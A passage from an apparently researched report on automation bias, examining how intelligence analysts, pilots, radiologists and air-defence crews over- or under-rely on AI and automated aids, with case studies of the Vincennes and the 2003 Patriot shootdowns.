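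Better evidence of reluctance comes from the last experiment, in which 124 current and former NGA business analysts and editors counted the mistakes in short texts. Of those who could choose their format, 68% chose the single figure. Having a choice seems to have kept people interested, since 89% of those with a choice finished the task, compared with 45% of those without one. Hood reports that people who chose the single figure were as accurate as people assigned the table. This comparison is shaky, because so many people without a choice dropped out that those who stayed may have been unusually diligent. His average error counts for the two formats are also identical to his averages for self-reported reliance, so one pair is probably a misprint.

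These two experiments suggest that more detail can help professionals perform better without making them more deferential. But in both, a careful person could find the right answer by looking harder at the picture or the text. An analyst judging whether a government intends to attack can't check the AI's answer that way. Extra detail would help her only if it revealed something she could test, such as the AI's reliance on a single informant.

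### How an assessment can lose its caveats

Caveats disappeared from intelligence assessments long before analysts used AI. In 2004 the Butler Review found that several British judgments before the Iraq war did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. British analysts now express uncertainty using two standard frameworks, the Probability Yardstick, which sets fixed terms for how likely something is, and the Analytical Confidence Rating, which conveys how well the evidence supports the judgment. An analyst could call an attack likely but report low confidence in that judgment because it depends on one untested source.

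The United States went through a similar reform. The Belfer Center (2024) traces US analytic standards to a law that drew on the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set out the standards in a directive, *ICD 203*, which requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods.

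An analyst who uses an AI system also has to describe its error rates and training data. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) propose a way to condense this information. They wrote the study for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, at the request of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for ministers. Under their proposal, the analyst first reduces the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then combines them into one rating of "statistical confidence". This rating helps her choose the probability term and the confidence statement.

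Some simplification of this kind is unavoidable, since few ministers could use a page of error rates. But accuracy and consistency describe the model's overall performance. To judge a particular alert, the analyst also needs to know how common the flagged event is.

Suppose an AI system examines images of a neighbour's army bases and labels each period of unusual activity as either an exercise or preparation for an attack. Its developers tested it on equal numbers of each. It flagged 90% of the attack preparations and wrongly flagged 10% of the exercises, so 90% of its alerts in the test were right. In real life, only one in 20 periods of unusual activity is preparation for an attack. Out of 2,000 such periods, 100 would be attack preparations, and the system would flag 90 of them. The other 1,900 would be exercises, and it would flag 190 of them. Only 90 of the 280 alerts, or 32%, would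 be right.

One morning the system flags a base, and the alert goes up the chain:

| Stage | Wording | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| System output | "Attack preparation. Accuracy 90% on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and exercises. Not tested on winter images." | – |
| Technical summary | "Attack preparation (model accuracy 90%)." | The make-up of the test set and the lack of winter images |
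| Analyst's draft | "AI analysis of imagery gives a 90% chance that the brigade is preparing to attack." | That the 90% described the test, not this alert |
| Finished assessment | "The brigade is highly likely to be preparing to attack." | The AI's role |
| Spoken briefing | "They're getting ready to attack." | Any doubt |

Nobody in this chain lies, and each version is easier to use than the one before. The analyst makes the worst mistake when she treats the model's accuracy in a test as the probability that this alert is right. After that, even a minister who reads carefully can't recover the 32%. She could give "highly likely" the weight it normally deserves and still rely far too much on the AI.

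Asking for a second source may not help. Suppose an allied intelligence service reports that its own AI has flagged the same base. If the allied system is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, the probability of an attack rises from 32% to 81%. If it is a similar model that examined the same images, the probability may stay at 32%. An assessment that mentions "two sources" would read the same in both cases. Hughes and colleagues describe related dangers, such as one model's output becoming another's input, or a biased model steering the collection of new data that seems to confirm its predictions.

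Analysts can also add doubt that the evidence doesn't justify. An analyst who distrusts the system might soften a sound alert to "some indications of unusual activity", and the minister would then ignore a warning she should have taken seriously.

### What senior British officials wanted to know

Hughes and colleagues spoke to 30 people in interviews and focus groups, including intelligence analysts and assessment staff. They then ran an exercise with 16 senior officials from across the British government. The officials faced a simulated threat to an election and received intelligence based on the invented output of a plausible AI classification system.

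The officials questioned AI-generated intelligence much more closely than they normally questioned other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted evidence from other sources to support the AI's findings. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to work out its cause, so they would probably be more willing to accept its report that tanks had moved than its explanation of why. They would open an investigation based on an AI finding, but they would not take high-stakes action on that finding alone.

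A minority of officials wanted technical detail, such as the system's past performance, how its makers had evaluated it and what data they had trained it on. These more expert officials led the discussion and partly shut out the rest. One participant felt unable to make a decision because they knew "so little about AI". Officials in that position might defer to whichever colleague sounds most technical, which could produce the same errors as deferring to the system.

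This caution resembles that of the American experts who were less willing to act on intelligence that an AI had analysed. But the exercise had no comparison group of officials who received the same intelligence from a human source, so it can't show how much of the caution was due to the AI. It also can't show whether the officials were too cautious, because Hughes and colleagues did not measure whether the officials' decisions were right. They acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

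The officials also knew they were dealing with AI and had a technical expert in the room to answer questions. A minister who reads an ordinary assessment may have neither advantage. Hughes and colleagues explain that busy readers are expected to take an assessment's confidence ratings at face value, and one of their interviewees thought a report had gone wrong if its reader needed any skill to interpret it. For such readers, most of the checking has to happen before they receive the assessment.

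### Telling readers that AI was involved

Most of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted thought that a finished assessment would usually need only to say that AI had been used. Even that might be unnecessary if the AI's part was minor, such as checking one source against another. They worried that a detailed description of a tool could lead readers to give it extra weight and neglect other evidence, and that readers sceptical of AI might need more reassurance about its limits. Labelling could therefore increase or reduce readers' deference to AI.

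ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires American intelligence agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can omit the notice to protect operations, sources and methods, or security. Staff remain responsible for conclusions they draw with AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Federal News Network and MeriTalk reported that ODNI also issued standards in December 2024 for citing public and commercial information, including AI-powered services, in intelligence products.

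The rule leaves analysts considerable discretion. If an analyst reads an AI summary of 500 intercepts and then writes her own judgment, she must decide whether the summary substantially influenced her, and people are often poor judges of what influences them. The directive also largely exempts free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who used one to test her reasoning might not have to tell her readers.

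An AI label is of little use by itself, even if it survives to the final page. In the army base example, a cautious minister who saw "produced with AI" would discount the warning and a trusting one would not, but neither would learn that such alerts are right about a third of the time. A sentence giving that figure would be more useful than a watermark.

Hughes and colleagues recommend putting such information in layers, keeping the assessment itself readable to anyone and providing technical details on request. They also want official guidance on how to word AI-related uncertainty and when to disclose AI's role. They recommend a review of analysts' training needs, basic training for decision-makers and their staff, and short optional briefings from experts just before high-stakes meetings. They also call for formal accreditation of the AI systems that analysts use.

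If details are available only on request, the readers who most need them may not know what to ask for. A briefing just before the meeting would help more, provided that the expert explains how reliable this kind of alert is and doesn't just describe the model. Accreditation could have the same effect as the "extensive testing" label at West Point, which made cadets more willing to change their answers even though the advice was no better. The system in the example might well be accredited because it is 90% accurate. Hughes and colleagues partly guard against this by also asking each organisation to check that a system suits the specific problem, which could reveal how rare real attack preparations are.

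Hughes and colleagues present the training for decision-makers as a way to build trust in AI-based assessments, which would help only officials who now trust them too little. They also expect officials to ask for less reassurance as AI becomes part of daily life, until the briefings may no longer be necessary. But officials would not learn how often AI is right about a foreign army by using it every day to draft letters.

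## Pilots, doctors and other trained professionals using automated aids

Pilots and radiologists should be better placed than most people to notice a machine's mistakes, because they do their tasks every day and have the instruments or the image in front of them, whereas a minister who reads a finished assessment can seldom check it herself. Psychologists began testing whether trained professionals do notice these mistakes in the 1990s, when airlines were automating more of the work of flying.

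### Simulated flights with an imperfect aid

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight simulated flights, 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, called for a button press. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

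Skitka told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that their gauges and map never were, so they should have ignored the aid whenever it contradicted the instruments. Instead, they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), and only one student resisted all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce (41%), while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%).

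These students underestimated the aid. On average they put its accuracy at about 82%, when it was right about 94% of the time, so they would have seemed cautious if judged by a questionnaire.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. On these figures, each correct prompt added about 0.13 correct responses and each failure subtracted about 0.52. The aid would therefore have stopped helping once it failed on more than about a fifth of events, assuming students kept relying on it as heavily.

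Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional judgment more directly by studying pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. They varied how far the pilots had to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. That result suggests that making someone formally responsible for a decision may not make them check the machine. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable prevents errors, because conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more.

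When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. An inquiry that relied on a crew's memory might therefore conclude that the crew had checked the instruments and found that they agreed with the computer.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation hadn't announced, and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. A second person may add little protection if she watches the same screen and assumes that her partner is checking it.

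In a later study by Mosier's group, more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. This may be because they had seen the automation work correctly many more times.

### Divided attention and the reliability paradox

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute such results to how people divide their attention. A pilot with several tasks watches the automated one less because the others require more of her attention. They conclude that both experts and novices do this, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

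A pilot who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, may have looked without taking in the reading, or may have taken it in and discounted it. Requiring her to look at the gauge would help only in the first case.

Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review describes a reliability paradox, in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This may be because operators seem to gain less by watching an aid the better it has performed, and occasional poor performance gives them reasons to keep checking.

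Despite the paradox, armed forces can be safer with a more accurate machine, even when its operator catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one warning system is wrong in 10% of cases and its operator catches 80% of the errors. Another is wrong in 1% of cases, but its operator catches only 20% of the errors. Over 1,000 cases, the first system and its operator let 20 errors through, and the second let 8 through.

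Her inattention might be sensible in routine work, since she would have to check 100 cases to find one error. It becomes dangerous when a single error could be catastrophic. How much people should rely on a machine therefore depends on how harmful its mistakes could be as well as how often it makes them.

People may also carry their trust from one system to another. Kahn and colleagues' 2024 report on automation bias cites research on drivers who used a more capable automated system first and then trusted other, possibly worse, systems to a similar degree. Knowing the product may not do much to prevent excessive trust. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested its Autopilot and became so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

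#### Workload and verification

Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. Many researchers had thought it occurred only when people had several tasks at once. A pilot can check a gauge with a glance, but a doctor may have to repeat the whole analysis to check a diagnosis, in which case the aid has saved her no work.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its answers become harder to confirm independently. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous or rare cases and under time pressure. It is also stronger when software lets a doctor accept a suggestion without giving a reason or checking it.

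But the evidence on workload is mixed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants acted on wrong alerts and missed prescribing errors that the software hadn't flagged. Neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made these mistakes more common, although the researchers had expected both to. When the alerts were correct, participants made far fewer prescribing errors.

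### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how much experience protects doctors from an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers simulated an AI that suggested a category for each mammogram, and the radiologists thought it was a real new product. To make the system credible, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

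| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that saw only those results could not have distinguished its strongest readers from its weakest. When the AI was wrong, the more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones misread more than half of the mammograms.

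The differences in the last column overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from right ones. If the rates in the table applied to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right, while copying every suggestion would have given them 70%. They lost more by rejecting right suggestions than they gained by overruling wrong ones, so the differences don't show that these radiologists would have done best to trust the AI less in every case. The very experienced group got about 71% right, barely better than copying.

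*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them about ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds) to make the right decision, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The paper also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often.

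*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Patients received unnecessary drugs as a result in 10% of cases.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can present a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose, which might make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it covers tested it directly.

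*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a randomised experiment with 20 radiology residents at two stages of their training. They judged breast-imaging cases that came with a language model's estimate of the patient's risk. The senior residents were much less likely to be misled, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If a junior resident had an even chance of being misled, a senior resident's chance would be about 8%. An effect this large from only 20 people needs confirmation, and the cases contained written descriptions instead of images. All the participants were still in training, so the experiment can't show whether another twenty years of practice would help.

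Automated aids can mislead qualified doctors too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning, even when the model was wrong.

Doctors may not feel any less confident when an AI has led them to a wrong answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. The AI made them more confident even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases, and they felt that the work took less mental effort. A minister might therefore learn less from asking an adviser how sure he is if he has consulted an AI.

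Professionals may also rely too little on automated aids. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The physicians may have rejected good advice or failed to ask for it.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. But a few doctors could have copied a few serious errors without making the notes look different overall.

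### When professionals give AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists made too little use of an AI. The researchers asked 227 radiologists to estimate the chance that chest X-rays showed various conditions, sometimes with the AI's estimate beside the image. They compared the answers with the combined judgment of five specialists, each with at least ten years' experience.

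By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its estimates reduced the average gap between their answers and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues describe how people combine the two sources with an equation:

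log-odds of final judgment = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × log-odds of own judgment

The AI's evidence is the amount by which its result should change the log-odds. Someone who combines the two correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. For the radiologists, the best-fitting values were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should have had.

They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30% based on the same shadow. If she has already considered all the evidence the AI used, she should lower her estimate. But because 30% is well above the usual 10%, she may count it as further evidence of disease and raise her estimate to about 59%.

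#### Overconfidence among members of the public

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a different reason for under-reliance among American adults recruited online. In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged whether statements were true with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. They would have done better to copy it when it was confident, but their own judgment helped when it put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, where they got about 62% right.

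These participants gave the AI's evidence close to its proper weight but greatly overrated their own. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. A simple version of the equation gives *b* = 0.8 and *d* = 1.6 for them.

To compare the two groups, suppose half of all statements are true. A person's own research suggests a 20% chance that a particular statement is true, while the AI's independent evidence suggests a 90% chance that it is.

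| Who combines the estimates | Weight on AI's evidence | Weight on own evidence | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who weighs both correctly | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Someone with the radiologists' weights | 0.26 | 0.88 | 34% |
| Someone with the public's weights | 0.8 | 1.6 | 39% |

Both groups would call the statement false even though the evidence suggests it is more likely true. With the radiologists' weights, the error comes mainly from discounting the AI, and with the public's, from overestimating their own knowledge. In the fact-checking study, correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points out of a possible 2.2, while correcting the neglect of AI would have added only 0.1.

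Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to it. The national security professionals who discounted forecasts from both people and algorithms fit the first description, although they may also have been overconfident. This is still a guess, because the two experiments used different tasks and AI systems as well as different participants.

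People can under-rely on an aid without being vigilant. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI rated it as uncertain. They put less effort into checking whether the AI was right, and then gave too much weight to what little they found.

As AI improves, people will lose more accuracy by ignoring its advice. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly by itself. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people who saw its assessments and made the final decision would get 83.0% right. That estimate assumes they would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

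#### Why the radiology experiments disagree

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment seem to have given the AI far more weight than those who read the chest X-rays did. Part of the difference comes from what was measured, since even someone who gives generally good advice too little weight will make more mistakes when that advice is wrong. But giving the AI a weight of about a quarter would be unlikely to lower accuracy to 20%.

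The form of the advice may explain more. The mammogram readers saw a category already chosen by a system that had just been right ten times in a row, while the X-ray readers saw a probability and had to decide what to do with it. An experienced doctor may therefore rely too much on one system and too little on another.

Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses of the X-ray experiment showing that neither a radiologist's experience nor her unaided accuracy reliably predicted whether AI would help her. Radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from AI.

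### Remedies that researchers have tested

Warnings and training have had limited effects. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Training may lead people to question an instruction on the screen, but when the aid misses a problem, it displays no instruction to question.

*Check the box!* reports an experiment in which 93 people used an AI system to select job candidates. In the first task, participants who had learned that the system made errors clicked on one set of detailed pages 22 times on average, compared with 12 times in the control group. But they spent about half as long as the control group on the broader pages at the same level, so the warning may have redirected their attention more than it increased it. Participants made responsible for the decision clicked on the detailed pages about 15 times,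 little more than the control group.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Another option is to make people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who did this were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This would help people who defer too much and harm those who defer too little. One version of the chest X-ray experiment also took the unaided judgment first, and Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of diagnoses. But they used that version to study how people update their views, not to test a remedy.

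Training people with a faulty aid may do more to get them checking again, because a failure affects their later reliance more strongly than a success does. In a laboratory experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that those who had experienced rare failures during training later checked the aid more thoroughly. The training did not eliminate the problem, and it requires instructors to know how the aid is likely to fail.

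The fact-checking study found a clearer gain from dividing the work between people and the AI. In its second stage, participants got 68.9% of statements right without AI assessments and 72.3% with them. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases in which it was confident and people decided the rest with its help. It was 74.7% when people decided the rest without seeing the AI's assessments.

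The division worked because the researchers had tens of thousands of statements with known answers, which they used to turn the AI's raw scores into accurate probabilities. A hospital can build a similar record from past scans, but an intelligence agency has few past crises to use.

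## Air-defence crews and targeting staffs

Air-defence crews also have to decide how far to rely on a machine, but they have minutes at most, and relying on it too much or too little can kill people. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down, although the ship's computers held data that contradicted them. In 2003 American missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after their software reported enemy missiles that weren't there.

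### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their course, speed and altitude, and the identification codes their transponders sent. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a military and civilian airfield, and US commanders had warned of trouble over the Independence Day weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

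The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared data recordings from the USS *Vincennes* with the crew's testimony.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, civilian code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
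| 06:50 | Climbing past 6,000 feet, civilian code only | Reported a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles away | Told the regional commander that an F-14 was approaching; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | The captain put off firing |
| 06:53 | 11,000 feet, 15 miles away, still climbing | An operator began to report that it was descending |
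| 06:54 | 12,950 feet, 10 miles away, still climbing | Fired two missiles |

The missiles killed about 290 people.

The F-14 label probably came from a real signal that the crew attached to the wrong aircraft. The identification supervisor had a separate device that read transponder codes from one chosen area. He left it set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew on, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis recorded only the airliner's civilian code. The supervisor announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screens in front of the captain.

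The mistake about altitude is harder to explain, and the inquiry never established its cause. The operator who coordinated tactical information kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, when his own display would have shown it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. The operator might have read out the falling range and others mistaken it for altitude, or he might have confused the two numbers himself.

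His superiors didn't catch the mistake. The captain's main adviser on air defence had an altitude reading on his console, but he relied on reports from men he trusted and passed them on. The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats and habitually let his operators read the console. The large screens couldn't show altitude. Rogers made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat, and he had less than a minute once the aircraft came within about ten miles.

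The captain of the USS Sides, about 18 miles to the east, saw the same aircraft and judged it no threat. But the aircraft was not flying towards his ship, and he was not in a gun battle, so the comparison doesn't show that his crew were better at using their equipment.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors had mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on what he was told, but might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's system alone. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, and censured the air-defence adviser for failing to check it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one fact would have changed the outcome, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure on Crowe's recommendation. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would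 still have been "assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

If Crowe was right, the first label mattered most. An operator applied it as the aircraft left the coast, apparently under a standing instruction, before anyone had assessed what the aircraft was.

In a 2024 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The inquiry supports the weaker claim that Aegis displayed a steady climb and a civilian code, which a warplane can also send. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. Nothing in the inquiry suggests that the crew read the altitude correctly and then rejected it because it came from a computer. They also trusted one machine reading, the stray military code, far too much.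 The accident is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, although the crew would have done better to follow what Aegis recorded.

Their memories were unreliable too. Several operators recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of firing, but Aegis recorded that figure 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the aircraft fell. The error also reached Washington, where Crowe's first public account put the plane at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

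### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was intercepting ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar.

Early on 23 March, local time, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew had seen the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried its transponder, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

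The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the misclassification to several failures. The Patriot software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado fitted that definition as it began to descend. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to rely solely on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery to learn what else was in the air.

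If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it taught them to recognise threats more than to spot false alarms. The British board listed that training and the firing doctrine among the contributory factors. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures in what they perceived as self-defence. The two findings are compatible, because a crew that follows procedures can still rely too much on a machine if the procedures require it.

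The crew may not have shown automation bias of their own. They committed an error of commission, but they ran the check that was available to them, and the lack of a transponder reply seemed to confirm what the screen displayed. On the Vincennes, by contrast, a glance at a console would have revealed the mistake.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that batteries kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, led the service's internal work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

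Then interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either didn't know or forgot that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired by itself. The missile searched for a target where the ballistic missile should have been and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

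An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight. Unlike in the Tornado shootdown, nobody decided to fire. The director misunderstood what his order would do, so a crew with perfectly calibrated trust in Patriot's classifications could have made the same mistake.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so the two mistaken engagements seem rare, at about one for every 20,000 sorties. But Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so 18% of them were mistakes. The 18% figure is closer to what an operator needs to know when the system recommends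 firing.

Even that figure combines two kinds of target. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct, and the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but Patriot's success against ballistic missiles gave crews little reason to trust it to identify anti-radiation missiles.

### How organisations set deference in advance

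The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have similar capabilities. With either system, the crew can identify aircraft themselves or let the system do it. The system can also recommend targets for the crew to engage, or fire without human input. Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army and Navy chose to use them.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred use | Automatic engagement, the default in 2002 guidance | Decisions by the crew |
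| Identification | Left largely to the software | Several qualified sailors, who can identify a track manually even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that the equipment may fail |

A Patriot operator's job in 2003 had a good deal of deference to the software built into it. In automatic mode, the system fired if she did nothing. To stop it, she had to notice a problem, be confident that the software was wrong and act against her training within about a minute. A system that waits for approval holds fire if the operator does nothing, so the same operator, with the same opinion of the software, would produce different results in the two modes.

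The default matters less if operators approve everything. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. In his view, the Army could meet its requirement for "positive human control" with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

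The Army came to prefer Patriot's automatic mode only after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley recounts that engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. When Patriot entered service in 1984, crews were instructed not to use automatic mode. During the war, Patriot engaged Iraqi Scuds too fast for people to control each step. The Army came home confident in the system, then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers of automated air defence, but he could not persuade the people developing Patriot and its training to be more careful.

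Patriot's history is better evidence of policy's influence than the comparison with the Navy, because it involves one service and one family of equipment. But policy's effect is still hard to isolate, because the Army changed its preferred mode as it gave Patriot a new and much faster target, ballistic missiles, against which heavy automation was hard to avoid. The Defense Science Board accepted that a largely automatic protocol would be necessary in a heavy missile attack, but objected that Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

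An organisation can also reduce deference by order. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from its own controllers. Patriot did not fire again in the campaign, whatever the crews thought of the software. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so it is unknown whether the delay in getting permission would have led to deaths. The Army later taught trainees to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley writes that it did not make training much longer.

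It therefore helps to distinguish an individual's bias from an order to accept a machine's output. If an operator's superiors require her to accept it, her obedience is little evidence of her own judgment, and the question is whether they set the right level of reliance, as they sometimes do. Under their manual, F/A-18 pilots must leave a catapult launch to the computer but monitor it closely, as Kahn notes. Training falls between bias and orders, because a crew drilled for years to trust a system may come to believe in it as well as obey it.

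The remedy also depends on this distinction. A course on automation bias might help an officer who trusts a system too readily, but it would not help one who doubts the system and has orders to fire within 30 seconds of an alert.

### What a few accidents can show

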